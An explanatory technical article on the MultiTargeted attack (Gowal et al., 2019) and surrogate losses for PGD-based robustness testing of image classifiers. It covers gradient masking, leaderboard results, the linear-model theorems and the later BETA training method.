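# DeepMind's MultiTargeted attack and surrogate losses for PGD-based adversarial testing

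## How robustness was measured before October 2019

MultiTargeted is a method for testing whether small changes to an image can make an image classifier give a wrong answer. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind introduced it in October 2019 in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*. Like most such tests, it starts from an image that the classifier gets right and uses the classifier's gradients to search for a nearby image that the classifier gets wrong. MultiTargeted runs this search separately for each wrong class, whereas earlier attacks usually ran it against all of them at once.

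*Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) describes a photograph that a network labelled a three-toed sloth with more than 99% confidence. After each pixel was changed by at most 0.0078, the network labelled the photograph a race car, again with more than 99% confidence. Researchers call the changed image an adversarial example.

### Adversarial risk and robust accuracy

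A classifier gives each class $i$ a raw score $z_i$, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest logit. Before testing a classifier, the tester chooses a threat model, which is the set of changed images the test may use. This is usually the ℓ∞ ball, the set of images in which no pixel differs from the original by more than ε. Typically ε is 0.3 for MNIST (handwritten digits, with pixels running from 0 to 1) and 8/255 for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that this threat model matches real attackers poorly. They defend it because it is precise enough to test and because a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions.

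Write $f$ for the classifier, $y$ for the true class of image $x$, and $S(x)$ for the allowed set. The adversarial risk is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\xi \in S(x)} L(f(\xi), y)\Big].$$

If $L$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the inner maximum is 1 when some allowed change to the image makes the model answer wrongly, and 0 otherwise. The expectation is then the failure rate, and robust accuracy is one minus that rate.

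The maximum is hard to find. An MNIST image has 784 pixels that can all change independently, so nobody can check the whole ball, and random sampling is a poor substitute. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails on one in a billion inputs. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

So testers run an attack, a search for a good $\xi$ that may not find the best one. Suppose a classifier gets 940 of 1,000 test images right and an attack breaks 400 of those. The measured robust accuracy is 54%, but the 540 remaining images are a mixture of those that no allowed change can break and those on which the search failed. A better attack can only remove images from this group. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and a weaker attack makes the defence look better.

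### Projected gradient descent and its losses

The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD). It needs a slope to climb, and the yes-or-no fact of misclassification has none: the 0–1 loss is flat almost everywhere and jumps at the boundary between classes. An attack therefore maximises a differentiable stand-in, the surrogate loss $\hat L$. Two were common before October 2019:

$$\hat L_{\text{cross-entropy}} = -z_y + \log \sum_i e^{z_i}, \qquad \hat L_{\text{margin}} = -z_y + \max_{i \neq y} z_i.$$

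The margin loss is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong. Cross-entropy has no such threshold. With ten classes, a value below log 2 (about 0.69) guarantees a right answer and a value above log 10 (about 2.30) guarantees a wrong one, but a value in between can occur with either. The two losses are still similar, because the largest wrong logit dominates the sum in the cross-entropy when it is much larger than the other wrong logits. Gowal and colleagues found that the two perform about equally on most models, with the margin loss slightly better in some cases.

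One step of PGD, in its most common form, is

$$\xi^{(k+1)} = \mathrm{Proj}_{S(x)}\Big(\xi^{(k)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\xi}\, \hat L(f(\xi^{(k)}), y)\big)\Big).$$

The gradient gives, for every pixel, the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel brightens. The sign function keeps only the direction of each rate, so each pixel moves up or down by the step size α. If the step takes the image outside the ball, the projection returns it to the ball. For ℓ∞, this means clipping each pixel to within ε of its original value. For example, if a pixel started at 0.50 with ε = 0.3 and a step takes it from 0.79 to 0.82, it is clipped to 0.80. The procedure is strictly gradient *ascent*, although it is called descent. A single step from the original image with α = ε is the older fast gradient sign method (FGSM).

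Each of these settings can affect the measured robustness. Many testers used the sign function and cross-entropy with α fixed at around ε/10, and Gowal and colleagues report that this combination was suboptimal on every dataset and model they had tried over the previous year. They preferred Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step for each pixel using its past gradients. Adam gave more consistent results and depended less on the choice of α, although the sign function did better on some models with saturating activations such as the sigmoid.

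PGD also gets stuck on local maxima, so evaluators usually restart it from new random points in the ball and keep the best result for each image. In the baselines of MadryLab's *MNIST challenge* (2017), a public contest run by Aleksander Madry's group at MIT, one run of 100-step PGD on cross-entropy reduced the accuracy of the group's network to 92.52%, and fifty restarts reduced it to 89.62%.

### Obscurity: when the attack is the weak part

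PGD can fail against a model that is not robust, even though adversarial examples exist. This happens when the model's gradients vanish, point in unhelpful directions, or are undefined because a component is not differentiable. The problem is called gradient masking, and a designer can introduce it by accident.

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, put a quantity on the problem. Let $L(\theta)$ be the true adversarial risk of a model with parameters θ, and $\hat L(\theta, f)$ the risk measured with a particular attack, which they write $f$. The model's obscurity to that attack is

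$$\text{Obscurity}(\theta, f) = L(\theta) - \hat L(\theta, f).$$

Nobody can compute the true risk, but any stronger attack gives a lower bound on it, and therefore on the obscurity. The definition also implies that a tester should ask whether the chosen attack would find a new defence's adversarial examples if they existed. Testers can often reason about this beforehand, but it is hard to know in advance whether the defence has any.

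For models with unusable gradients, Uesato and colleagues turned to SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation), an optimisation method from 1992 that needs only the model's outputs. At each step it draws random vectors $v_i$ whose entries are all +1 or −1, evaluates the loss $J$ at $x + \delta v_i$ and $x - \delta v_i$, and forms the slope estimate

$$g_i = \frac{J(x + \delta v_i) - J(x - \delta v_i)}{2\delta}\, v_i^{-1},$$

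with the inverse taken entry by entry. It averages these estimates, takes a step and projects as PGD does. (Their $J$ is the margin loss with its sign reversed, so they minimise it.) Because δ is a finite distance, the estimate can pick up a trend that the exact gradient, which describes only an infinitesimal neighbourhood, misses. The price is computation: they used a batch size of 8,192 for up to 100 steps.

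They then re-tested five published defences. The perturbation sizes below are on a 0–255 pixel scale.

| Defence | Data | Accuracy under the earlier type of attack | Accuracy under the stronger attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, ε = 8 | 75% | below 10% | SPSA |
| JPEG compression | ImageNet, ε = 2 | 15% | 0% | SPSA |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, ε = 2 | 36% | below 1% | gradient descent on the expected loss |
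| High-level Guided Denoiser | ImageNet, ε = 2 | 75% | 0% | PGD on the whole system |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, ε = 8 | 47% | no meaningful drop | SPSA |

PixelDefend uses a generative model to make each image more probable before classifying it, and gradients vanish when backpropagated through this long procedure. Its measured risk was 25% and its true risk was at least about 90%, a gap, or obscurity, of about 65 percentage points. This estimate is rougher than the others because the attack required so much computation that the test used only 100 images instead of 1,000.

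The High-level Guided Denoiser is a network that cleans an image before the classifier receives it. It had won a competition against more than 100 attacks whose designers had no access to it. Its "white-box" test had used adversarial examples made for the undefended classifier. Because the denoiser is differentiable, Uesato and colleagues could run ordinary PGD through the denoiser and classifier together, which reduced accuracy to zero.

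Adversarial training held up against SPSA. The method, from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry et al., 2017), trains a network on adversarial examples that PGD generates during training. Such a network kept 51% accuracy under SPSA, compared with 47% under PGD, and SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images. Uesato and colleagues took this as a sign that PGD was close to the best possible attack on differentiable classifiers, though they cautioned that it was "far from conclusive".

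Uesato and Pushmeet Kohli, the last author, went on to co-write the MultiTargeted paper. By March 2019 they belonged to DeepMind's Robust and Verified Deep Learning group, as did their co-authors Sven Gowal, Chongli Qin and Po-Sen Huang. The remaining co-author, Timothy Mann, was a collaborator. Kohli and colleagues described three lines of work there: searching for failures, training models to meet a specification, and proving that they meet it. Testing tends to overestimate how well a model meets its specification, and only a proof can give a lower bound. But in 2019 proof methods did not scale easily to large networks, so testers of those networks had to rely mostly on the quality of their attacks.

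### How to tell that an attack has done its job

Carlini and colleagues from Google Brain, MIT and Tübingen collected the practical lessons in February 2019. They mainly call for adaptive attacks, which the tester designs for the defence being tested, with full knowledge of how it works. Running existing attacks at default settings helps little, because their designers tuned them on earlier defences.

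Much of the remaining advice in "On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness" is a set of checks on the attack itself. If doubling the number of steps raises the success rate, the search had not converged. If gradient-free attacks do better than gradient-based ones, that is strong evidence of gradient masking. At ε = 0.5 on a 0–1 scale, any image can become uniform grey, so accuracy above random guessing suggests a broken test. The paper also recommends combining attacks image by image. Two attacks that each break 40% of a test set may together break anything between 40% and 80%, and their separate averages don't show the combined figure. The paper warns that its checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient, and that some ineffective defences would pass all of it.

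Similar loss values across PGD runs are not reliable evidence that a stronger attack would fail. Madry and colleagues had started PGD from 100,000 random points around test images and found many distinct local maxima with similar losses. They concluded that no attack using only gradients would do much better. *Enhancing Gradient-based Attacks with Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) repeated the experiment on two MNIST images. PGD failed from all 100,000 starting points, and its losses fell between 0 and 1, in the concentrated pattern Madry and colleagues had described. From the same number of starts, Wang and colleagues' Interval Attack found more than 50,000 adversarial examples.

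Their attack first computes guaranteed upper and lower bounds on the network's output over a small region around the current image. The bounds are parallel linear functions of the input, and their common slope serves as the gradient, so bounds of $2x$ and $2x + 3$ give a gradient of 2. The attack takes a few steps along this coarser gradient to reach a promising area, then runs ordinary PGD from there. Wang and colleagues had picked the two images because PGD failed on them and the Interval Attack did not, so the experiment doesn't show how common such images are. It does show that bunched losses don't imply a near-optimal attack. The overall gain on MadryLab's MNIST network was more modest. The Interval Attack succeeded on 11.6% of images, compared with 7.2% for PGD, but MadryLab's 50-restart baseline had already reached 10.4%.

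Researchers are still studying loss curves. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded loss curves from 20-step PGD runs at ε = 0.1 against two small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. One network was adversarially trained at ε = 0.1 and the other at ε = 0.2. Their average losses ended close together, at 0.388 and 0.440, and their accuracies under attack at ε = 0.1 were also similar, at 73.0% and 75.3%. Under attack at ε = 0.2, the first network kept 8.35% accuracy and the second kept 68.24%. Durgule concludes that loss curves do not reliably separate strong models from weak ones. But the two networks were similarly robust at the ε where the curves were recorded, so the experiment shows only that, for one small architecture, a curve recorded at one ε does not indicate robustness at a larger one.

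### The public leaderboards

No tester can certify that an attack is good enough, so the field used open competition. MadryLab published its adversarially trained MNIST network in 2017, at first keeping the weights secret. It then released the weights and opened a white-box leaderboard that November. MadryLab's *CIFAR10 challenge* (2017) followed the same format. Entrants submit a perturbed copy of the whole 10,000-image test set, and the lab checks that every pixel is within ε of the original and records the network's accuracy on the perturbed images. Entrants don't submit code, so the scores don't show how much computation an attack used. Zhang, Yu and colleagues, who developed the training method TRADES in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), posted their own models and similarly invited attacks. All these networks used some form of adversarial training,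 so entrants were competing to lower accuracy by a few more percentage points.

*Distributionally Adversarial Attack* (Zheng, Chen and Ren, 2018) took first place on both MadryLab leaderboards in August 2018. PGD perturbs each image separately, whereas this attack perturbs a set of images together, adding to each image's gradient a term that depends on the others. It aims to shift the data distribution as well as raise individual losses. With 10 restarts, it reduced the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 44.71%. Three days after that entry, Zheng submitted plain PGD with 10 restarts, which reduced accuracy to 45.21%, so the more complex attack was only half a point stronger.

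By mid-2019, according to Gowal and colleagues, the Interval Attack led on MNIST and the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) led on CIFAR-10. MadryLab's list includes a stronger MNIST entry dated 29 February 2019, but 2019 was not a leap year, so the entry is probably from 2020. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein presented FAB in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019). FAB looks for the smallest change that produces an error, rather than raising a loss inside a fixed ball, and the tester then checks whether that change is within ε. FAB also led the TRADES leaderboards from June 2019.

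In May 2018 Samarth Gupta entered a simpler attack on the MNIST board. It used the gradient of the difference between two logits, with a target class chosen for each image, and beat PGD with 50 restarts by about three quarters of a percentage point. Carlini and colleagues mention a similar idea in their recommendations. They say that aiming at each wrong class in turn can work better than one untargeted attack, even though an untargeted attack has the easier task in theory. Many untargeted attacks lower the model's confidence in the correct class, while targeted attacks raise its confidence in a particular wrong class, so the two searches can end at different inputs.

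## The October 2019 attack and its guarantee for linear models

MultiTargeted is ordinary PGD with a surrogate loss that changes from one restart to the next. For each run, Gowal and colleagues pick one wrong class $t$ and maximise its logit difference:

$$\hat L_t = z_t - z_y.$$

The margin loss is the largest of these differences at the current image. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* that this loss accounts for only one wrong class at each step, although another might lead to an error. MultiTargeted keeps the target fixed for a whole run, so even a class that starts far behind gets its own search.

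### The procedure

For a classifier with $C$ classes, the attack on one image runs as follows.

1. Choose a wrong class $t$.
2. Draw a random starting image from the threat model.
3. Take $K$ steps of PGD on $z_t - z_y$.
4. After every step, check the classifier's answer. If it is wrong, keep the image and stop.
5. If no step succeeds, start again from a new random image. After a fixed number of restarts, move to the next wrong class, until all $C-1$ have had their turn.

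The check in step 4 accepts any wrong label, so a run that targets "cat" succeeds if it reaches an image that the network labels "dog". MultiTargeted is therefore an untargeted attack, even though each run has a target.

The comparison with regular PGD depends on how many restarts the tester can run. With 180 restarts on CIFAR-10, a tester can use them all on the margin loss or run 20 for each of the nine wrong classes.

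Gowal and colleagues used the same settings for MultiTargeted throughout, because they had found it less sensitive to its settings than other PGD attacks were. They used the Adam optimiser with a step size of 0.1 for the first half of the run, 0.01 until three quarters of the way through, and 0.001 after that. With pixels running from 0 to 1 and ε = 8/255, the ball is about 0.063 wide in each pixel, so early steps can carry a pixel from one side of the ball to the other, and later steps make finer adjustments.

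### Why the starting point matters

A classifier with three classes and a single input number is enough to show the difference. Let the true class be 0, let δ be the change to the input, and let ε = 1. Suppose the two logit differences are

$$d_1 = -0.6 + 0.5\delta, \qquad d_2 = -0.5 - 0.7\delta.$$

| δ | $d_1$ | $d_2$ | Margin loss | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | wrong |
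| 0 | −0.6 | −0.5 | −0.5 | right |
| 1 | −0.1 | −1.2 | −0.1 | right |

The classifier never predicts class 1, because $d_1$ peaks at −0.1, but it predicts class 2 near δ = −1. The lines cross at δ ≈ 0.083. Above that point $d_1$ is larger, so the margin loss increases with δ, and an attack that starts there and takes small steps ends at δ = 1, where the classifier is still correct. A uniformly random start is above the crossing point about 46% of the time, so two restarts succeed with probability $1 - 0.458^2$, or about 79%. MultiTargeted does one run for each class. The run on $d_2$ moves towards δ = −1 from any start, so the attack always succeeds.

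Six restarts would raise regular PGD's chance of success here to 99%. But Gowal and colleagues also draw a case in which the slope towards the error begins close to the edge of the allowed range, and two restarts succeed only 25% of the time. At that rate, a tester would need about 32 restarts to reach 99%.

They then measured how often this happens in random classifiers of the same kind. They set the input to 0 and ε to 1, drew every weight and bias uniformly between −1 and 1, and treated the class with the highest logit at 0 as the true class. Across a million repetitions with three classes, regular PGD with two restarts succeeded on 96.16% of the inputs for which an error existed, while MultiTargeted succeeded on all of them.

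Regular PGD failed only when exactly one wrong class was reachable, and it still succeeded in 92.39% of those cases. It never failed when both were reachable, because either the two classes win at opposite ends of the range, so that both ends are errors, or they win at the same end and the margin loss slopes towards that end from every point. The two percentages imply that about half of the attackable inputs had a single reachable class.

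In tests with more classes and $C-1$ restarts, regular PGD again did worse when fewer wrong classes were reachable. Gowal and colleagues call a small number of reachable classes the hallmark of a good classifier, so regular PGD is likely to overestimate the robustness of better models the most.

In one dimension, a tester could check both ends of the range. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so its ℓ∞ ball has $2^{3072}$ corners. MultiTargeted needs only nine runs if the model is linear.

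### The two theorems

Theorem 3.1 of the paper assumes a model that is linear everywhere and a convex threat model, meaning that the straight line between any two allowed images contains only allowed images. With at least $C-1$ restarts, MultiTargeted always finds an optimal attack and, according to the theorem, is stronger than regular PGD on the margin loss or cross-entropy. Theorem 3.2 extends the guarantee to a model that is linear only within the allowed set $S(x)$ around the image under test.

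The core of the proof is that two maxima can change places. Write $d_i(\xi)$ for the logit difference of class $i$ at image $\xi$. Then

$$\max_{\xi \in S(x)} \max_{i \neq y} d_i(\xi) = \max_{i \neq y} \max_{\xi \in S(x)} d_i(\xi).$$

Both sides equal the largest entry in a table with a row for every allowed image and a column for every wrong class. The left side takes the largest entry in each row and then the largest of those, while the right side does the same by columns. The largest entry is positive exactly when an adversarial example exists. Because the two sides are equal, finding the best image for each class separately and keeping the best of those solves the original problem.

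This identity holds for any model and any threat model. Linearity and convexity matter because each run also has to reach the maximum of its own $d_i$. Suppose a run stops at $\xi$ when another allowed image $\xi'$ has a higher $d_i$. Because the allowed set is convex, it contains the whole line segment from $\xi$ to $\xi'$. A linear $d_i$ increases steadily along that segment, so the run could still have increased it. With enough steps of a suitable size, the run therefore cannot get stuck below the maximum.

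The margin loss has no such guarantee. For a linear model, it is the maximum of several linear functions, so it is convex, with a valley where the leading wrong class changes. An attack that starts on the wrong side of the valley climbs away from the image with the highest loss. The global maximum of the margin loss equals the best result of MultiTargeted's separate runs, so MultiTargeted only makes that maximum easier to find.

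For a linear model and the ℓ∞ ball, each column even has a formula for its maximum (ignoring the limits on pixel values):

$$\max_{\xi} d_i(\xi) = d_i(x) + \epsilon\,\lVert w_i - w_y \rVert_1,$$

where $w_i$ is the vector of weights that produces logit $i$. The first term is how far class $i$ trails on the original image, and the second is how much ground it can make up. In the example above, class 1 trails by 0.6 and can make up 0.5, while class 2 trails by 0.5 and can make up 0.7.

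### Where the guarantee stops

Both assumptions can fail. In an appendix, Gowal and colleagues keep the classifier linear, with two inputs and three classes, but make the allowed set non-convex. In one arrangement, projected ascent reaches the worst-case corner from a larger region of starting points with the margin loss than with the logit difference. After a slight shift of the input, the reverse is true. Projected ascent can get caught in a recess of such a set, and it follows a different path for each loss because the gradient of the margin loss changes direction where the leading class changes.

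The usual image threat models are convex, so in practice the assumptions fail because the network is not linear. Gowal and colleagues consider the set of all logit vectors that the allowed images produce. They argue that the linear analysis still applies if this set is convex, but they can prove nothing if it is not.

However, convexity of the set of reachable logits doesn't guarantee that gradient ascent will find the strongest attack. For example, a network might have two classes and one input number, with the true class's logit always 0 and the other logit a continuous curve with several peaks. The reachable logits form a straight segment, which is convex, but gradient ascent can still stop at a low peak. The local linearity that Theorem 3.2 assumes rules this out. No deep network meets that assumption exactly, so for real classifiers the theorem gives a reason to expect MultiTargeted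 to do well when the network is nearly linear around the image. Gowal and colleagues expected this of adversarially trained networks in particular.

Either loss can produce the stronger attack on a non-linear model, so the paper also describes a combined attack, PGD+MT. Like MultiTargeted, it runs PGD on each of the $C-1$ logit differences, but it then adds a run on the margin loss. On a ten-class problem, each cycle therefore has ten runs and takes about 11% more computation than MultiTargeted. PGD+MT keeps the guarantee for linear models because it still includes every logit difference.

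### Attacking only the leading classes

One run per wrong class is practical with ten classes, but the ImageNet benchmark has 1,000. Gowal and colleagues therefore allow the tester to attack only the $T$ wrong classes with the highest logits.

This ranking is based on each class's logit difference on the original input and ignores how much a perturbation can increase it. If the first logit difference in the example were $-0.4 + 0.3\delta$, class 1 would rank first on the original input, but its logit difference would still peak at −0.1. With $T = 1$, the attack would target only class 1 and miss the misclassification as class 2. The theorems therefore apply only when the attack targets the full set of classes.

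Gao and colleagues measured the loss on adversarially trained networks. They ranked the wrong classes by predicted probability on the unperturbed image, which gives the same order as ranking by logits, and compared the result with an attack on every class.

| Data | Performance kept, top 3 | Performance kept, top 5 | Time needed, top 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.13% | 99.78% | 33.58% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.49% | 99.82% | 3.11% |
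| SVHN | 98.78% | 99.67% | 33.33% |

The saving is largest on CIFAR-100, where the full attack has to target 99 wrong classes. Ranking the classes on adversarial examples instead of the original image helped only a little. If the full attack breaks half of a CIFAR-10 test set, attacking only the top three classes would raise measured robust accuracy by a little over 0.4 percentage points. That is almost as large as the gap between the Distributionally Adversarial Attack and plain PGD in 2018.

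### The theorem and cross-entropy

The statement of Theorem 3.1 includes both cross-entropy and the margin loss, and its proof treats them together. But the swap of maxima works only for the margin loss, because cross-entropy adds up contributions from all the wrong classes. The image with the highest cross-entropy may still be classified correctly, even by a linear model.

Take three classes and two inputs, $a$ and $b$, each between −1 and 1, with

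$$d_1 = -2 + 2a - 0.1b, \qquad d_2 = -2 - 0.1a + 2b.$$

In these terms cross-entropy is $\log(1 + e^{d_1} + e^{d_2})$. It is convex, so its maximum lies at a corner.

| $(a, b)$ | $d_1$ | $d_2$ | Cross-entropy | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | −0.1 | −0.1 | 1.03 | right |
| (1, −1) | 0.1 | −4.1 | 0.75 | wrong |
| (−1, 1) | −4.1 | 0.1 | 0.75 | wrong |
| (−1, −1) | −3.9 | −3.9 | 0.04 | right |

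Cross-entropy is highest at (1, 1), where both wrong classes score close to the correct class but neither overtakes it. An attack that maximised cross-entropy perfectly would return that point and wrongly suggest that the classifier is robust. MultiTargeted returns (1, −1) or (−1, 1), both of which are misclassified. Ascent on the margin loss also succeeds here from almost any start, since it goes to (1, −1) when $a > b$ and to (−1, 1) when $a < b$. Restarts help when the problem is a bad starting point, but here the problem is cross-entropy itself, because its global maximum is a point that the model classifies correctly.

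The theorem's guarantee therefore covers the margin and misclassification. For a linear model, MultiTargeted finds a misclassification whenever one exists, so an attack that maximizes cross-entropy cannot cause more images to be misclassified. MultiTargeted does not always find the highest cross-entropy.

Robey (2024) makes the same point with a different linear classifier in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Pennsylvania. The threat model is a disc of radius 0.8. Maximising cross-entropy leaves the true class ahead, with logits of 0.2, 0 and 0, but attacking each class separately finds a point where a wrong class leads by 0.57 to 0.43.

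The thesis also compares a ten-class classifier's possible outputs on two images. On the first, the classifier assigns 11% to the true class, 9% to one wrong class and 10% to each of the others. On the second, it assigns 49% to the true class and 51% to one wrong class. Only the second is an error, but its cross-entropy is 0.71, compared with 2.21 for the first.

### BETA: the best of the per-class attacks, used in training

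The thesis chapter reproduces work that Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) published as *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*. They start from the fact that standard training uses cross-entropy as an upper bound on the error. Lowering this bound is a sound way to reduce the error, but raising it does not guarantee that the error rises, so cross-entropy suits training but not the attack. Adversarial training normally uses the same loss for the network and the attacker. Robey and colleagues use a different loss for each, which makes the game non-zero-sum.

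BETA, short for "best targeted attack", starts with one random perturbation for each wrong class and uses an ordinary optimiser to increase that class's logit difference. It then returns the perturbation with the largest difference. When MultiTargeted is used for testing, it is enough to record whether any run succeeded, but training needs a perturbed copy of every image. If every run fails on an image, BETA still returns the perturbation that came closest to succeeding. The training procedure then updates the network to lower its cross-entropy on the perturbed copy, and repeats.

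Robey and colleagues prove that maximizing the logit difference over all classes and allowed perturbations yields an adversarial example whenever one exists. They contrast this result, which holds for any classifier, with Theorem 3.1, which holds only for linear models. But their result assumes that the attacker has found the true maximum, while Theorem 3.1 addresses when gradient ascent will find it. On a deep network, their BETA attack therefore has no stronger guarantee than MultiTargeted.

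BETA did well as a test of trained models. On nine robust CIFAR-10 networks, BETA with 30 steps and one restart gave accuracies that differed by 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points from those of AutoAttack, the standard ensemble of four attacks, and took about a fifth of the time on average. AutoAttack's own targeted component, also limited to 30 steps and one restart, matched BETA or did slightly better on all nine networks.

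The main claim for training with BETA is that it removes robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack peaks partway through training and then falls. Robey and colleagues trained small CIFAR-10 networks and tested both the best checkpoint and the last one. APGD in the table is a version of PGD that adapts its step size.

| Attack or method used in training | 40-step PGD, best | 40-step PGD, last | APGD, best | APGD, last |
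|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 45.91% | 39.45% | 44.36% | 42.62% |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 47.76% | 42.92% | 43.34% | 41.33% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 45.22% | 45.00% | 44.32% | 44.12% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 49.20% | 48.70% | 45.27% | 45.25% |

The networks trained with BETA lost almost no robustness between the two checkpoints. But at the best checkpoint, ten steps of BETA gave about the same robustness as ten steps of PGD, so BETA adds little with early stopping. The measured overfitting also depends on the attack used. The PGD-trained network lost 6.5 points under 40-step PGD but only 1.7 under APGD.

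Robey names BETA's extra computation as a limitation, because it computes a perturbation for every class and keeps only the best, whereas standard adversarial training computes one per image. A smoothed variant wastes less computation by keeping all the perturbations and weighting each by its logit difference, but it still runs the attack once per class.

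## Tests against tuned PGD in 2019 and against later losses

The theorems cover only linear models, so the evidence for MultiTargeted on deep networks is experimental. Gowal and colleagues gave regular PGD and MultiTargeted the same number of gradient steps per image. They tuned regular PGD by grid search over optimisers, step sizes and losses, and reported whichever variant broke the most images. MultiTargeted used fixed settings, and its step-size schedule was among those in the grid. The design therefore tends to favour regular PGD, particularly because the step count excludes the computation used for the grid search.

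### Four CIFAR-10 networks and three ImageNet networks

All four CIFAR-10 networks were WideResNet variants. MadryLab and the TRADES team supplied one each. The other two were a 106-layer network trained partly on unlabelled images and a network that the DeepMind team trained itself. With 200 steps per run and ε = 8/255, MultiTargeted gave the lowest accuracy on all four. Targeting only the two leading wrong classes clearly beat regular PGD on every network except MadryLab's.

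Regular PGD stopped improving as the team added restarts, but MultiTargeted caused errors on more images with the same number of steps, so the plateau overstated the networks' robustness. MultiTargeted with one restart per target class, nine runs in all, did better than regular PGD with hundreds of restarts. Gowal and colleagues attributed this to the problem in their one-dimensional example. For some images, they argued, very few starting points lead regular PGD to an error.

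DeepMind attacked three ImageNet networks at ε = 16/255, using the first 1,000 test images. Two came from Xie and colleagues: a standard ResNet-152 and a version with "denoise" blocks, which filter the network's internal features. DeepMind trained the third, giving up some accuracy on unperturbed images (51.4%, against 64.1% and 66.8% for the other two) to gain robustness. MultiTargeted was stronger than tuned PGD on all three networks once it targeted at least two classes.

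The denoise network appeared more robust than the standard one under regular PGD, but the two were about equal under MultiTargeted. Changing the loss therefore changed the defences' ranking as well as their scores. Gowal and colleagues suggest that the denoise network has fewer reachable wrong classes, the condition under which regular PGD does worst. They did not count those classes, so this is a conjecture. They also note that Xie and colleagues had tested attacks towards randomly chosen classes, so the two sets of results don't necessarily conflict.

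### The leaderboard results

For the public leaderboards, the team used runs of 1,000 steps. Regular PGD and MultiTargeted each had 1,800 runs per image on MNIST and 180 on CIFAR-10, and PGD+MT had slightly more.

| Network | Tuned PGD | MultiTargeted | PGD+MT | All three combined | Previous best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MadryLab, MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 88.21% | 88.43% | 88.36% | 88.18% | 88.42% (Interval Attack) |
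| MadryLab, CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 44.51% | 44.05% | 44.03% | 44.03% | 44.51% (FAB) |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10, ε = 0.031 | 53.70% | 53.07% | 53.07% | 53.05% | 53.44% (FAB) |

Each test set has 10,000 images, so 0.01 percentage points is one image. On CIFAR-10, MultiTargeted found adversarial examples for 46 more images than tuned PGD on MadryLab's network and 63 more on the TRADES network. On MNIST, it found them for 22 fewer images than tuned PGD.

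The paper's abstract reports 88.36% on MNIST and 44.03% on MadryLab's CIFAR-10 network for MultiTargeted, but both figures are for PGD+MT. On CIFAR-10 the difference is only two images and doesn't change the ranking. On MNIST, MultiTargeted alone broke one image fewer than the Interval Attack, so it ranks above that attack only when combined with PGD. The best MNIST result in the paper came from ordinary PGD with good settings and a lot of computation.

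Additional computation alone lowered accuracy much less on CIFAR-10. With 1,000 steps per image, tuned PGD reduced the TRADES network's accuracy to 54.05%. Using 180 times as many steps lowered it by another 0.35 percentage points, and switching to MultiTargeted at that higher step count lowered it by a further 0.63 points.

Combining all three attacks image by image fools the model on at most three more images than the best single attack does. Gowal and colleagues infer that their best attack misses only a few adversarial examples. However, all three attacks are versions of PGD with closely related losses, so they may fail on the same images.

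### Why MNIST was different

Gowal and colleagues explain the MNIST result by local linearity. If a network is far from linear around an image, each run is more likely to get stuck, so an attack needs many restarts on the same loss. MultiTargeted has to divide its restarts among nine losses, which leaves fewer for each.

To measure linearity, the team took 100 random points in the allowed set around a test image, computed the gradient of one logit at each point and stacked the gradients in a matrix. In a linear model all 100 gradients are identical, so the matrix has only one non-zero singular value. The faster the singular values fall, the more the gradients point along a few shared directions. The team averaged the singular-value curves over all logits and ten test images. The curves fell faster for three CIFAR-10 networks than for the MNIST networks, and among the MNIST networks they fell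 fastest for a small one that the team had trained.

If the explanation is right, MultiTargeted should do better on the small network, and it did:

| MNIST network | Regular PGD, 180 runs | MultiTargeted, 180 runs | MultiTargeted, 1,620 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MadryLab | 88.49% | 88.89% | 88.45% |
| DeepMind, same size | 91.98% | 92.96% | 92.05% |
| DeepMind, smaller | 74.13% | 73.56% | 73.11% |

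The last column is also consistent with this. With 180 restarts for every class, MultiTargeted roughly matches regular PGD on the two larger networks but uses nine times as much computation.

These results also help separate linearity from the number of reachable classes as explanations for regular PGD's failures. On MNIST, MultiTargeted won on the least robust network and lost by the most on the most robust one. Linearity can account for that order, but the number of reachable classes probably can't. If regular PGD failed mainly because few classes were reachable, MultiTargeted's advantage should grow with robustness.

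Still, the evidence is limited. Within MNIST, the account depends on one small network, which differs from the others in size and robustness as well as linearity. The comparison between MNIST and CIFAR-10 changes the data, the architecture and ε. The test is also weaker than the paper suggests. A logit equal to $\sin(w \cdot x)$ passes perfectly because its gradients are all parallel to $w$, but it also has many peaks where an attack can get stuck.

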